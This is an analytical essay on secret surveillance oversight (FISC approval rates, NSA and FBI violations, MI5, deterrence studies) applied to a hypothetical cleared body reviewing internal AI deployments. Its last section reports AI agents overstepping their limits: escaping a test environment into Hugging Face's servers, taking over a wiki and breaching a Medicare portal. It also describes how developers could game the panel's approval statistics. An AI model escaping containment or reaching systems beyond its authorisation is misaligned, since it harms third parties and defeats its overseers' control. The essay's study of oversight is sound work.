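1. Filing a request is costly. Intelligence officers spend time compiling it, and lawyers who face the same few judges every week embarrass themselves by filing a bad one.
2. In an ordinary lawsuit, the two sides tend to settle when the outcome is obvious, so judges mostly see the close cases. An ex parte applicant has nobody to settle with. It can only file or do nothing, so it files the obvious winners and forgets the obvious losers.
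3. The government can predict the outcome very well. It has filed tens of thousands of requests, and in doubtful cases the judge's preliminary view tells it what will happen.
4. It therefore files almost nothing that it expects to lose, and the approval rate comes out near 100%.
5. If the judges became stricter, the government would file fewer requests or better ones, and the rate would hardly change.

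This is a selection effect, because the requests that reach a ruling are not a representative sample of the surveillance that officials would like to do. The judge's preliminary signal matters most, since lawyers respond to it by fixing or dropping requests that might be denied. Clarke says that without the signal, the government would probably file many requests with an 80% or 90% chance of success, and the denials would add up.

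Clarke then checked other one-sided proceedings. Judges approved 99.93% of the 50,419 criminal wiretap requests that state and federal agencies made between 1968 and 2012. In the year to September 2008, they granted 760 of 763 requests for delayed-notice warrants, which let investigators search a place and tell the owner afterwards. Approval rates were somewhat lower outside law enforcement. Connecticut courts approved 90% of one-sided requests for restraining orders in domestic abuse cases between 2009 and 2013, and the US patent office has accepted 92% of requests to re-examine a patent.

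So Ruger was wrong that the FISC's record had no parallel. The lower rates also fit the theory, because a person seeking a restraining order may go to court only once in their life, with little idea of what the judge will accept and a strong reason to try anyway.

One weakness of the comparison is that wiretap judges might also be rubber stamps. Clarke calls this objection credible but says it applies to one-sided proceedings in general, not just the FISC. That is a fair defence of the FISC, but it doesn't help anyone designing an AI panel, which would probably be one-sided too. Another weakness, which Clarke also notes, is that defendants in ordinary criminal cases can usually contest wiretap evidence at trial. This gives prosecutors a reason to file carefully that intelligence agencies mostly lack.

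Some defenders claim more than Clarke does. Brenner (2013), a former inspector general of the NSA, argued in *The Data on FISA Warrants* that the FISC looks tougher than the wiretap courts, which turned down only five of 13,593 applications between 2008 and 2012. Over Clarke's longer period, however, the FISC approved a very slightly higher share of applications than the wiretap courts did. If Clarke is right about selection, a gap of a few hundredths of a percentage point is not evidence that either is tougher.

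### The quarter of requests that changed

In October 2013 the court published its first figure for how often matters change before a final ruling. Walton (2013) told Congress that the court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted between July and September, either in the facts the government supplied or in the powers the judge granted. The figure excludes corrections of typing errors.

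The government's report for 2013, quoted in Lin (2015), *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"*, recorded changes to 34 of 1,588 surveillance applications. That is about 2%, far below Walton's figure. Part of the gap exists because Walton's figure also covers requests for business records, which the judges modified much more often. Most of it comes from changes the government made to its drafts before filing.

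Brenner took the new figure to mean that the court "bounces" a quarter of applications. That goes too far, since adding a paragraph of evidence to an application isn't the same as bouncing it. Walton wrote that the exchanges were mostly informal and that it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. The figure also covers only three months, starting a few weeks after the first Snowden story. Walton thought the period typical, but Techdirt's *FISA Court Argues To Senate That It's Not A Rubber Stamp* (2013) objected that by then the court knew people were watching.

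The more serious problem is that a single percentage covers both trivial and important changes. A judge who asks for one more fact about a target counts the same as a judge who halves the length of the surveillance. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the data was "practically useless" without knowing how the court had pushed back. Lin was more generous, writing that critics could still complain that 76% went through unchanged, but that this is a long way from 99%.

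### The courts' own count since 2015

The USA Freedom Act of 2015 required the federal courts to publish their own statistics every year. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which compiles them, measures outcomes against the government's draft application. If the government drops a draft after learning that the judge would not grant it, the courts record a denial. If the judge's comments change the terms of the proposed order, they record a modification. Typical modifications are a shorter period, a new reporting duty, a different description of the target, or different rules for handling the information collected.

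The table covers requests for electronic surveillance and physical searches, which make up most of the court's work. Its figures come from the courts' reports, EPIC's table and, for 2025, the Department of Justice (2026).

| Year | Requests received | Granted as proposed | Modified | Denied in part or in full | Share modified or denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from 8 June) | 857 | 697 | 155 | 5 | 19% |
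| 2016 | 1,485 | 1,141 | 310 | 34 | 23% |
| 2017 | 1,372 | 948 | 353 | 71 | 31% |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 830 | 245 | 67 | 27% |
| 2019 | 863 | 586 | 224 | 53 | 32% |
| 2020 | 489 | 334 | 121 | 34 | 32% |
| 2021 | 391 | 271 | 97 | 23 | 31% |
| 2022 | 324 | 221 | 80 | 23 | 32% |
| 2023 | 329 | 243 | 71 | 14 | 26% |
| 2024 | 308 | 228 | 64 | 15 | 26% |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 | 82 | 18 | 39% |

(For 2015 the courts counted partial denials as modifications. In 2023 and 2024 one request was still pending at the end of the year.)

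The Justice Department still publishes the older count of final filings, which can differ widely from the courts' count. For 2025, the department reports 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, all approved, eight of them with modifications. In the courts' count of surveillance and search requests for the same year, judges granted only 61% as proposed. For 2018, the department recorded one final application denied in full and one in part, while the courts counted 27 denied in full and 40 in part.

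Walton's 24.4% included cases where the government added facts to its application, while the courts' figures count a modification only when the proposed order itself changes. The rise to 39% in 2025 therefore probably understates the change, if the two periods are otherwise comparable.

Comparing the new series with the old one has misled people. EPIC's *US Courts Release Revised Report on FISA* (2017) announced that the court had denied more applications in 2016 than in the previous 36 years, but the earlier reports had left out most of the withdrawn drafts. A year later, headlines reported record denials in President Trump's first year, although the courts had used the new counting method for only two and a half years. FPRI's *Trump's First Year Sees a Record Number of FISA "Denials"* (2018) warned that the raw numbers alone "offer little analytic insight", and emptywheel's *Contrary to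 Reports, We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number* (2018) disputed the claim.

Even by the courts' count, outright refusals are rare. Counting every type of request, judges refused 30 in full in 2018 (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2019) and none in 2024. In 2025 they refused three of the 257 surveillance and search requests. If partial denials count as approvals with changes, the approval rate that year was still about 99%.

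The first column has changed far more than the others, with requests falling by more than four-fifths between 2016 and 2025. The fall could reflect a stricter court, since Clarke's theory predicts that strictness reduces requests. But the FBI may instead have become warier after the scandal over its errors about Carter Page, or its priorities may have changed. emptywheel's *The FISA Court Rejected Far More Applications Last Year* (2018) raises another possibility, that the government sometimes moves its wiretapping elsewhere when the court rejects a practice.

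### How much should the rate change anyone's mind?

A small calculation helps here. Suppose someone knows only that a secret court approves nearly everything. At the start they think it equally likely that the court is lax, and grants more or less whatever arrives, or diligent, and tests each request properly. Bayes' rule says to multiply those starting odds by how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under the other:

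odds that the court is lax = starting odds × (chance of such a rate if lax ÷ chance of such a rate if diligent)

If a lax court always produces a near-unanimous approval rate, the strength of that rate as evidence of laxity depends on how often a diligent court would produce one too. When officials screen their requests well, a diligent court might do so 90% of the time. For someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the court is lax, the odds of laxity become 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11 to 1, which raises that belief to only about 53%. If a diligent court would produce such a rate just 5% of the time, the odds become 20 to 1 and the belief rises to about 95%.

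Critics and defenders therefore disagree mostly about the chance that a diligent court would approve nearly everything. Clarke's argument and the preliminary signal suggest that this chance is high. If it is 90%, the approval rate barely changes people's views, so someone who was already 80% sure that the court was lax becomes about 82% sure. This may be why the rate has been quoted for so long without settling the disagreement.

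If the Justice Department screens its requests well in one year, it probably does so in the next, so the thirty-third near-perfect year adds almost no evidence beyond the first. Treating the 33 years as independent would wrongly push belief in a lax court to 97%, because 0.9 multiplied by itself 33 times is about 0.03.

The modification figures are separate evidence that somewhat favors the defenders. If a diligent court has an 80% chance of asking for substantive changes in about a quarter of cases, and a lax one has a 40% chance, the probability that the court is lax falls from 53% to about 36%. The 80% and 40% are guesses. A critic who thinks lax courts ask for paperwork changes as often as diligent ones would stay at 53%.

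### What screening cannot show

The critics' best answer is to accept everything Clarke says about selection and point out that screening explains why the government wins without showing that the court demands strong evidence. Good lawyers bring only requests that meet the court's standard, so they win almost all of them whether that standard is high or low. If the standard is low, they bring many more requests. So when Waxman and other defenders reply that officials seldom bring weak cases, they can only mean cases that are weak by the court's own standard.

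Clarke's data support the point that an approval rate doesn't show how demanding a legal standard is. James Carr, a former FISC judge, had explained the high approval rate by saying that the law sets a low standard of proof. Clarke persuasively replied that delayed-notice warrants require investigators to show more, yet judges approve them about as often.

Outsiders would have to read the standard, and at the FISC the part that mattered most was secret. For years its judges checked applications for the phone-records programme against a reading of Section 215 that the public could not see or contest, and the appeals court in New York later found that the section did not cover the programme. This happened even though the judges appear to have been diligent. Walton's letter says that the court handled these applications with a "more exacting" version of its usual process, in which the government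 filed earlier and both the staff lawyer and the judge spent longer on each one. In 2012 the judges also modified 200 of the 212 applications under Section 215.

Defenders can reasonably say that this case was unusual. The standard for ordinary requests, probable cause, is in a public statute. Carr testified that new legal questions come up only "once in a very great while", and the court's significant opinions are no longer entirely secret. But the court's answer to a single new question about phone records affected millions of people, and the routine approvals did not make that answer right.

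The selection effect can also keep such questions from reaching a ruling. In 2017 the court told the government in three cases that it was considering appointing an outside advocate, because the drafts raised a new or significant point of law. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the government then dropped the proposals or changed them so that they no longer raised the question. The prospect of an opponent may have stopped three doubtful ideas, or officials may have avoided an unfavourable precedent and kept the ideas for later.

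### Figures that would separate a strict court from a lax one

The most useful figure would be a breakdown of the changes the courts make to applications. A strict court would often remove targets, shorten surveillance or refuse a method of collection, while a lax one would mostly ask for extra paperwork. The courts publish partial denials separately but count all other changes as "modified", so an added reporting requirement counts the same as a shorter authorisation.

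Withdrawn drafts also need a separate category. They are currently counted among the denials, with no indication of why the judge objected or whether the agency later did the same thing under another legal power. Some refusals are only a stage in a negotiation. In February 2025 the court denied the government's request to use Section 702 for counternarcotics, then approved a new counternarcotics certification seven weeks later, according to ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Readers would need to know what changed in between. A refusal can also be reversed on appeal. In 2002 the FISC cut back two applications, and the court of review ordered it to grant them as submitted.

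None of these numbers measures whether the approvals were correct. To measure that, someone with access to the underlying files would have to check a random sample of granted requests and count how often the facts were wrong or fell short of the standard. They could also plant weak requests. Either test would reveal a lax court even if its applicants screened their requests perfectly. Refusal rates from Dutch, Canadian and British overseers can't replace these tests, because agencies in those countries also choose what to submit.

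### A 99% approval rate for AI

Suppose a security-cleared body reviews requests to deploy models internally and approves 99% of them. If the body has been running for years, has a clear standard and gives developers preliminary feedback on draft requests, the approval rate would be very weak evidence of whether it was strict. The rate alone would not justify a critic's claim that the body was captured or a developer's claim that its deployments were safe.

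A near-unanimous approval rate would be more worrying in the panel's first year or two. Clarke's explanation depends on applicants who can predict the decision, and a new panel would have no track record. It would also be applying untested phrases such as "adequate monitoring" to models whose abilities its members had never seen before. Developers would misjudge its decisions fairly often, so a diligent panel should refuse or send back a noticeable share of early requests. If it approved nearly all of them straight away, either the standard was very easy to meet or the developers had helped to write it, unless the panel had settled everything at the draft stage. The count would therefore have to include drafts.

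The number of requests would also be small. If five developers each filed twenty requests a year, a 99% approval rate would mean one refusal in a hundred requests. A panel that refuses 3% of requests on average would refuse one or none in about one year out of five, so nobody could tell it from a more lenient panel on a single year's results.

Developers would also have some control over which requests count toward the approval rate. A company could file a separate request for every minor renewal, so that easy approvals far outnumbered the one request that mattered, such as permission for a model to start training runs without asking a person. It could also describe a use so that it fell outside the panel's remit, which would keep that use out of the statistics.

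## What have secret overseers found, stopped or deterred?

Approval rates don't show whether an overseer is strict or lax, so what secret overseers have caught is more useful evidence. Declassified opinions and official reports describe several serious violations of surveillance rules that courts and inspectors dealt with without the public's knowledge. In most of these cases, the agency or government lawyers noticed the problem first, and the overseer then demanded explanations, withheld powers or insisted on changes. Overseers have also approved surveillance based on false statements, sometimes for years.

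### Phone records in 2009

When the FISC first approved the bulk collection of phone records in 2006, it allowed NSA analysts to look up a number in the database only if specific facts gave them reasonable suspicion that it was linked to a terrorist group. But the NSA also ran an automatic system that compared each day's new records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested it. In January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met the court's standard.

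Justice Department lawyers noticed the discrepancy that month, when NSA staff briefed them on the system, and told the court within a week. Until then, the NSA had assured the court in regular reports that every number on the list met the standard. On 2 March 2009, Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the NSA had "so frequently and systemically violated" the safeguards that they had never worked effectively. He barred the agency from searching the database without the court's permission for each number, except to prevent an imminent threat to life. The restriction lasted until September, while the NSA reviewed its whole system and reported further violations.

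This case helps the defenders a good deal. No outsider could have compared a secret list with a secret standard, and Walton imposed serious consequences on the NSA. However, the court had accepted inaccurate reports for almost three years. Although it enforced the conditions of its approval strictly, it then let the programme resume under the same reading of Section 215 that the appeals court in New York rejected in 2015.

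### Domestic emails and "about" collection

Most of what the NSA collects on foreigners abroad under Section 702 comes from internet companies, but the agency takes some directly from the cables that carry internet traffic. In May 2011 government lawyers told the FISC that the equipment on the cables sometimes captured whole bundles of messages, such as a view of someone's inbox, when only one message involved a target.

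Judge John Bates wanted to know how many of these messages were between people inside the United States. The NSA examined a random sample of about 50,000 captures by hand, from which Bates concluded that the agency was collecting up to 56,000 purely domestic messages a year. In October 2011 he ruled that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. He complained that this was the third time in under three years that the government had admitted to misdescribing a major programme. The NSA tightened its rules within weeks and later deleted what it had taken from the cables before the change.

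The cable equipment also picked up messages that mentioned a target's email address, even if neither the sender nor the recipient was a target. The NSA called this "about" collection. Because the cable data contained so many Americans' messages, the 2011 rules barred analysts from searching it for particular Americans.

The NSA's inspector general and compliance staff found that analysts were doing so anyway. The government told the court in October 2016, a few weeks after a hearing at which it had not mentioned the problem, and Judge Rosemary Collyer blamed an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA. She put off renewing the programme's annual approval while the agency looked for the cause. In spring 2017 the NSA ended "about" collection. According to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026), the volume of Americans' communications contributed to that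 decision. Among the published cases, this is the closest the FISC has come to ending a type of surveillance, although the NSA made the final decision.

### FBI searches for Americans

An American's emails to a foreign target can end up in the Section 702 data, and the FBI can search its share of that data for the American's name, phone number or email address. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) explains that each search must be intended to retrieve foreign intelligence, be reasonably tailored to do so, and rest on specific facts suggesting that it will.

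From about 2016, reviewers in the Justice Department's National Security Division noticed a sharp rise in searches that broke this rule. Many FBI staff had misunderstood it, and they could run searches in large batches, so one bad criterion produced many violations at once. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2018), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved part of the government's annual request and refused the rest. It found that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

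The FBI then required its staff to write down their reasons for searching for an American, but serious violations continued in 2020 and 2021. The Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by critics of the programme, lists baseless searches for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI also searched for a sitting state judge, according to the ACLU's *Government Releases New Court Opinions Highlighting Further Abuse of Warrantless FISA Surveillance*. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2022) examined the FBI's deficiencies again and approved its procedures anyway.

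Compliance improved after the FBI adopted a second round of reforms in 2021 and 2022, in response to FISC orders and instructions from the Justice Department's leaders. The FBI began requiring prior approval for sensitive searches and changed its systems to prevent accidental ones. In 2024 Congress wrote several of these measures into law. It also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for information about an American, and the Justice Department to audit every such search afterwards.

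The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) gives the share of reviewed FBI searches that broke the rule as 1.8% in the court's April 2023 opinion, 4.2% a year later, 1.1% in September 2024 and 0.9% in March 2025. The inspector general's staff found that most of the remaining errors were administrative, such as typing mistakes. But they relied on the National Security Division's verdicts and did not check individual searches themselves.

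### The filter that nobody counted

These percentages covered only the searches that the FBI counted. One of its systems had a filter that listed people who had been in contact with a target. An agent could pick a name and read that person's messages. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so agents recorded no reason for it and sought no approval.

Justice Department reviewers learned of the filter in August 2024, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, and the FISC ordered the government to investigate whether using it counted as a search. In February 2025 the department reported that it did, and the FBI switched the filter off. The department could not say how many past uses had broken the rules because it lacked the historical data. In March 2025 the court approved the programme for another year.

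The problem came back when the FBI restored the filter with changes that the Justice Department had approved, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre* (2026), a Romanian news agency's summary of WIRED's reporting. The NSA and CIA reportedly had similar tools. On 17 March 2026 the FISC ruled that narrowing results to one American's messages is a search and ordered the agencies to "re-engineer" the filters, according to The American Prospect (2026), which cites talking points that the administration sent to Congress. The court also authorised collection for another year.

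The ruling is still classified. The government had until 13 September 2026 to publish it or a summary, but had released neither by late October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The Justice Department has reportedly appealed. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) points out that some reporters have confused this ruling with a separate secret opinion that Senator Wyden has warned colleagues about.

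The Brennan Center for Justice regards the filters as systematic evasion of the 2024 law. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, offers a more innocent explanation, that officials did not originally think of narrowing a set of results as a new search. That explanation is plausible, since the Justice Department approved the later version openly enough for the court to rule on it. Either way, the court rejected something the government's own reviewers had accepted, so the ruling is better evidence of independent scrutiny than a case where the court only acts on a violation the government has admitted.

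The secrecy of the ruling also let officials keep quoting a misleadingly good figure. ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), published eight days after the ruling, puts the FBI's compliance at 98.9%. The FBI counted 7,413 searches for Americans in the year to November 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026), so about 80 would have broken the rules. If agents had also made 1,000 uncounted searches through a filter, and each broke the rules, compliance would have been about 87%. The number of uncounted searches is unknown.

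*Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) quotes the FBI's director, Kash Patel, telling a recent hearing that the bureau's searches were over 99% compliant "per the FISA Court itself". The 2025 opinion does contain figures that high, but the judge also recorded in it that the filter had been running searches outside the normal controls. Patel was citing a secret court's approval while the government withheld the same court's criticism. Critics of a cleared AI body fear that a developer would do much the same.

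### MI5's data

In Britain, by contrast, a minister issues a surveillance warrant and a judicial commissioner, usually a retired senior judge, must approve it. The commissioners' office also inspects the agencies. In February 2019 MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, told the office it had lost proper control of intercepted material in one of its computer systems. MI5 could not be sure who had access to the material, how many copies existed or whether staff had deleted it on time.

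The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Lord Justice Fulford, sent inspectors to MI5 for a week. He found that MI5 had long known about the problems while giving the commissioners assurances that could not be reconciled with that knowledge. He placed the system under what he called "special measures", and the commissioners demanded stronger evidence before approving further warrants.

Fulford acted within weeks and had the power to stop new warrants, so this was a serious check. But his office had not found the problem on its own. Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, later brought a case before the tribunal that hears complaints against the intelligence agencies. In 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had been holding data unlawfully since late 2014 and that the Home Office had failed to make adequate enquiries despite warning signs. The adversarial case revealed more about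 ministers' role than the confidential inspection had.

### What the judges missed about Carter Page

In October 2016 the FBI asked the FISC for permission to monitor Carter Page, the former Trump campaign adviser, as a suspected Russian agent. One judge approved the request, and three others approved renewals in 2017. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications.

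The FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of the CIA for years, which made some of his dealings with Russians look less suspicious. It also did not disclose that the main source for a dossier it relied on had contradicted parts of the dossier. An FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a CIA source. The Justice Department later conceded that two of the four orders were invalid. Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the surveillance.

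The judges read the applications but not the FBI's files. Exchanges like those behind Walton's 24.4% figure can make an agency clarify what it has written, but a judge has no reason to ask about a fact that nobody has mentioned. Page could have supplied some of the missing facts, but nobody asked him because the process was secret. Horowitz's staff examined more than a million documents and interviewed over a hundred people only because the case had become a political scandal, so the discovery is weak evidence that similar omissions would be found in an ordinary target's case.

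Horowitz then checked whether other applications were as bad. FBI rules require agents to keep a file of documents supporting each factual claim in an application. His auditors chose 29 applications from eight field offices. The FBI could not find the file for four of them, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, an average of about 20 each. The Justice Department and the FBI reviewed the same applications and reported 209 errors to the court. They considered four of them material and concluded that none made an order invalid.

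The audit suggests that carelessness was common and that errors as bad as those in the Page case were rare. But it was not a full test, because the auditors did not choose the applications at random and the department's own lawyers largely decided which errors mattered. The method was also poorly suited to finding omissions, the worst kind of error. A file can support every statement in an application even if the FBI left out an important fact, such as a suspect's past work with the CIA.

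### Whether self-reports count

The table compares the cases by who noticed the problem and how long it had lasted.

| Case | Who noticed it | How long it had run | What changed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA phone-records alert list | Justice Department lawyers, during an NSA briefing | Nearly three years | Court permission for each search, for six months | September 2013, after Snowden's leaks |
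| Domestic emails in Section 702 data | The government, which told the court; the judge pressed for the scale | At least three years | Stricter rules, deletion of older data | August 2013, after Snowden's leaks |
| NSA searches of cable data for Americans | NSA inspector general and compliance staff | Up to five years | NSA ended "about" collection | April and May 2017 |
| FBI searches for Americans | Justice Department reviewers | From about 2016, with serious violations until 2021 | Partial refusal in 2018, then written reasons, prior approval and audits | October 2019 and May 2023 |
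| FBI filter | Justice Department reviewers; the court ordered a further investigation | Unknown | FBI switched it off, then restored a modified version | September 2025 |
| Later filters at the FBI, NSA and CIA | Not public; the court ruled against the government | Unknown | Court ordered a redesign; appeal reported | April 2026, through the press |
| MI5 data handling | MI5 itself | More than four years | Inspection, "special measures", tougher warrant checks | May 2019 |
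| Carter Page applications | Justice Department inspector general | About three years from the first application to the report | New accuracy rules; two orders conceded to be invalid | December 2019 |

Nearly all the known discoveries came from inside the government. Critics conclude that a secret court learns only what the people it supervises notice and choose to disclose. Walton told The Washington Post in 2013 that the court relied on the government for accurate information and had no capacity to investigate violations. Voluntary reporting has also been uneven. The NSA sent the FISC false reports about the alert list, and MI5 staff knew about their problem well before they told the commissioners.

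Defenders reply that officials look for and report violations because they have to answer to a judge. The FISC's rules require the government to promptly report any misstatement or breach to the court, and the inspector general's office concluded that oversight brought the FBI's improper searches to light.

Two comparisons favour the defenders. The GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, examined FBI "assessments", a preliminary kind of inquiry that the FISC does not supervise. The FBI relies on staff to report their own breaches of the rules on assessments, and it told the auditors that this probably undercounts them. The second comparison is with surveillance abroad under Executive Order 12333, which no judge supervises. According to Just Security, most of what the public knows about it comes from Snowden's documents and the occasional disclosure to persistent senators. The FBI's error rate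 for Section 702 searches, however, is public to a tenth of a percentage point. This second comparison isn't entirely fair, because Congress has also imposed more detailed rules and publication duties on Section 702.

The court also responds to reports in ways that an agency would be unlikely to on its own. Bates pressed the NSA for information on how many domestic messages it was collecting, and Collyer delayed a renewal. In December 2024 the government filed what was meant to be a final notice that an NSA search system complied with the rules. The judge did not think the information provided "fully supported" that conclusion and ordered the government to explain further.

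Judges can find a legal fault without a self-report if it is in a document they are reading. When the FISC refused the counternarcotics request in February 2025, the judge objected that the procedures didn't tell staff that intelligence about an American must be necessary to protect the country, not just related to the drug trade. But judges who hear mostly from one side may share its assumptions. In 2025 a federal court unsealed its ruling that warrantless searches of Section 702 data had violated the Fourth Amendment, as Common Dreams reports. That court had heard from a criminal defendant's lawyers. In its March 2025 opinion, the FISC still judged the programme as a whole and did not require each search for an American to pass a separate constitutional test.

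Most of the discoveries came from Justice Department reviewers and inspectors general, who could see the agencies' systems but did not run the operations, and who had to answer to a court or to Congress. This layer of oversight is fragile even in government. The FBI's audit office has had more than a dozen vacancies, and its head resigned in April 2025 after the bureau told staff that it would abolish the post. An AI developer has nothing quite like the Justice Department's reviewers. If a cleared body depended on reports from the engineers who use an internal model, those reports would resemble the FBI's self-reporting on assessments more than its reporting to the FISC.

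### Deterrence

Defenders also claim that secret review prevents abuses that officials would otherwise attempt. Prevented abuses leave no record, so a list of violations cannot measure them. An overseer that finds no abuses may be deterring them or failing to look for them. Evidence of deterrence has to come from how people behave when the chance of review changes.

FBI searches for Americans in an intelligence database fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, according to AP's *Report finds big drop in FBI's use of intelligence database* (2025). In 2024, Congress required prior approval and an audit for every such search. In a 2026 report, staff at the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) inferred that legal and administrative changes were deterring unnecessary searches, and credited prior approval with helping to reduce violations.

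There are several problems with this evidence:

- The 2024 count omits searches through the filter, so the true fall is unknown.
- The rules may have deterred proper searches too. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general that they feared agents were missing threats, and the PCLOB's staff had a similar worry.
- Congress acted after a public scandal, so the fall can't be credited to secret review alone.

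The timing of the earlier reforms helps a little with the last problem. The FBI made its 2021 and 2022 changes under orders from the secret court and the Justice Department, and compliance began to improve before the public could read the court's April 2022 opinion on the FBI's violations. ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2021 FISA Section 702 Certification* (2023) published that opinion on 19 May 2023. But the 2018 opinion had been public since October 2019, and the FBI knew that critics and legislators were watching.

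Field experiments can separate deterrence from these other influences. *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), by the economist Benjamin Olken, reports one in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Before construction began, officials told some of the villages that government auditors would definitely inspect their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. After the roads were finished, Olken's engineers dug samples from them, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared that with the spending the villages had claimed. The certainty of an audit reduced the share of spending that was missing by eight percentage points, from a little under 30%.

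This is good evidence that the expectation of inspection changes conduct, but it does not show that secret inspection does, because the auditors were to read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Dishonest officials therefore risked both punishment from above and shame before their neighbours, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

In the same experiment, Olken tried inviting more villagers, without promising an audit, to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This had little average effect on the missing funds, which supports the defenders' claim that outsiders without access to the facts achieve little. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the project jobs to their relatives, apparently shifting some of their misconduct to where auditors were less likely to object.

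Tax audits are a closer match for confidential oversight, because the authorities do not normally publish individuals' results. In a Danish experiment published in 2011 as *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Henrik Kleven and colleagues audited randomly selected taxpayers, and later sent letters warning of an audit to a random selection of taxpayers. Both led people to declare more self-reported income. They had much less effect on income that employers and banks had already reported to the tax office, where there was little room to cheat.

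So inspection can deter without public exposure, at least when the inspector can impose consequences. Taxpayers caught cheating have to pay what they owe and may be fined. The FBI's current arrangements are partly similar. The Justice Department audits every counted search for an American, and the bureau suspends a user's access to the data after an improper search. A judge who reviews a programme once a year poses a much weaker threat to any particular employee.

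A cleared AI body would need to create a similar expectation among the people who use internal models. Engineers have a reason to be careful if they are sure that someone will read the logs and that they will lose access to the model for a breach. Annual approval of the company's procedures doesn't give them that reason. The body could measure the effect as Olken did, by telling some randomly chosen teams that reviewers would check every run of an internal model and telling the others to expect checks on one run in twenty. It could then examine all the logs and compare the number of breaches.

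## How much public scrutiny of internal AI use could secret approval displace?

An approval can displace scrutiny only if that scrutiny exists or would otherwise have developed. Defenders of a cleared body say there is almost none to lose, which was close to true at the start of 2026. By December, a US federal agency had subpoenaed two developers, an Australian parliamentary inquiry had questioned both in public, and more than two dozen people had told a reporter about the companies' internal debates. Most of this scrutiny began when a model did something outside the company that was testing it. Models' routine work inside the companies still receives very little.

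### Disclosures that followed trouble outside

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) About six weeks later, on 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups it had invited to investigate, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, filed its *Complaint* (2026) to obtain the rules of the government's secret pre-release review. The complaint cites these reports as the kind of disclosure that safety work needs.

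Hugging Face was able to disclose the breach it suffered. OpenAI was much less open about an episode in the spring, when its agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history and published a report on 4 September. OpenAI officials had known about the takeover and chosen not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting cited in Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

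In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company's explanation was that the episode resembled others it had already described, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting behaviour that doesn't look like a traditional security incident. Both points may be true, but they show how much depended on the company's judgment of what was worth mentioning.

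No US law required OpenAI to report the episode, according to Fortune (2026), but the EU's AI Act may have. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that such reports go to regulators, not the public. So a confidential overseer may have known about the wiki before the researchers did, and outsiders cannot tell whether one did.

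The Australian case also took months to become public. In June an unreleased OpenAI model asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, by emailing a public inbox for security tips. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it.

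Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer later agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and some of them presumably had not known. So even people harmed outside the company do not reliably find out on their own.

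### Disclosures about routine work

Some disclosures did not depend on there being a victim. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which describe its models and how they behaved in tests, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes that most of these 24 happened in real use. Another 18 came from METR's own tests, and companies shared only two anonymously. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that the companies missed or kept to themselves.

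A developer usually publishes a system card when it releases a model. OpenAI admitted that it often saved up findings to publish in a single report or in the system card for a newly released model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. A model used only internally may therefore never get a card, although Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview while holding the model back.

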